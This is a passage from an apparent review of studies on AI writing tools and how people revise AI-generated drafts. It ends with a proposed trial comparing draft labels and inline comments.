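| Zhou and Sterman | Less AI text, more edits | Not rated | Not reported |
| Atlassian | None measured (reviewers only) | Not applicable | Fewer with polish; no figures for the label |
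| Welzel and Vincent | No comparison | Not rated | Not reported |
| Christenson and colleagues | Different requests to the chatbot | No clear difference | Not reported |
| *Who Owns the Text?* | More AI text, no more edits | No difference | Not reported |

Siddiqui and colleagues come closest to showing that a tool led people to think more deeply about their content, though they studied finished essays and not how students revised them. The comments in Word and the story fragments changed how people edited, but it is unclear whether this improved the result. Limiting access and personalising style mainly improved how people felt about the text.

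None of the trials shows that writers with a new tool corrected more of an AI draft's mistakes. Atlassian's proposal would be a good starting point for a trial that could test this. Researchers could ask people to finish the polished proposal themselves, randomly giving some a version labeled "Early Draft" and others a version with comments attached to passages. They could then count how many people in each group add the missing plan for getting employees to use the website.
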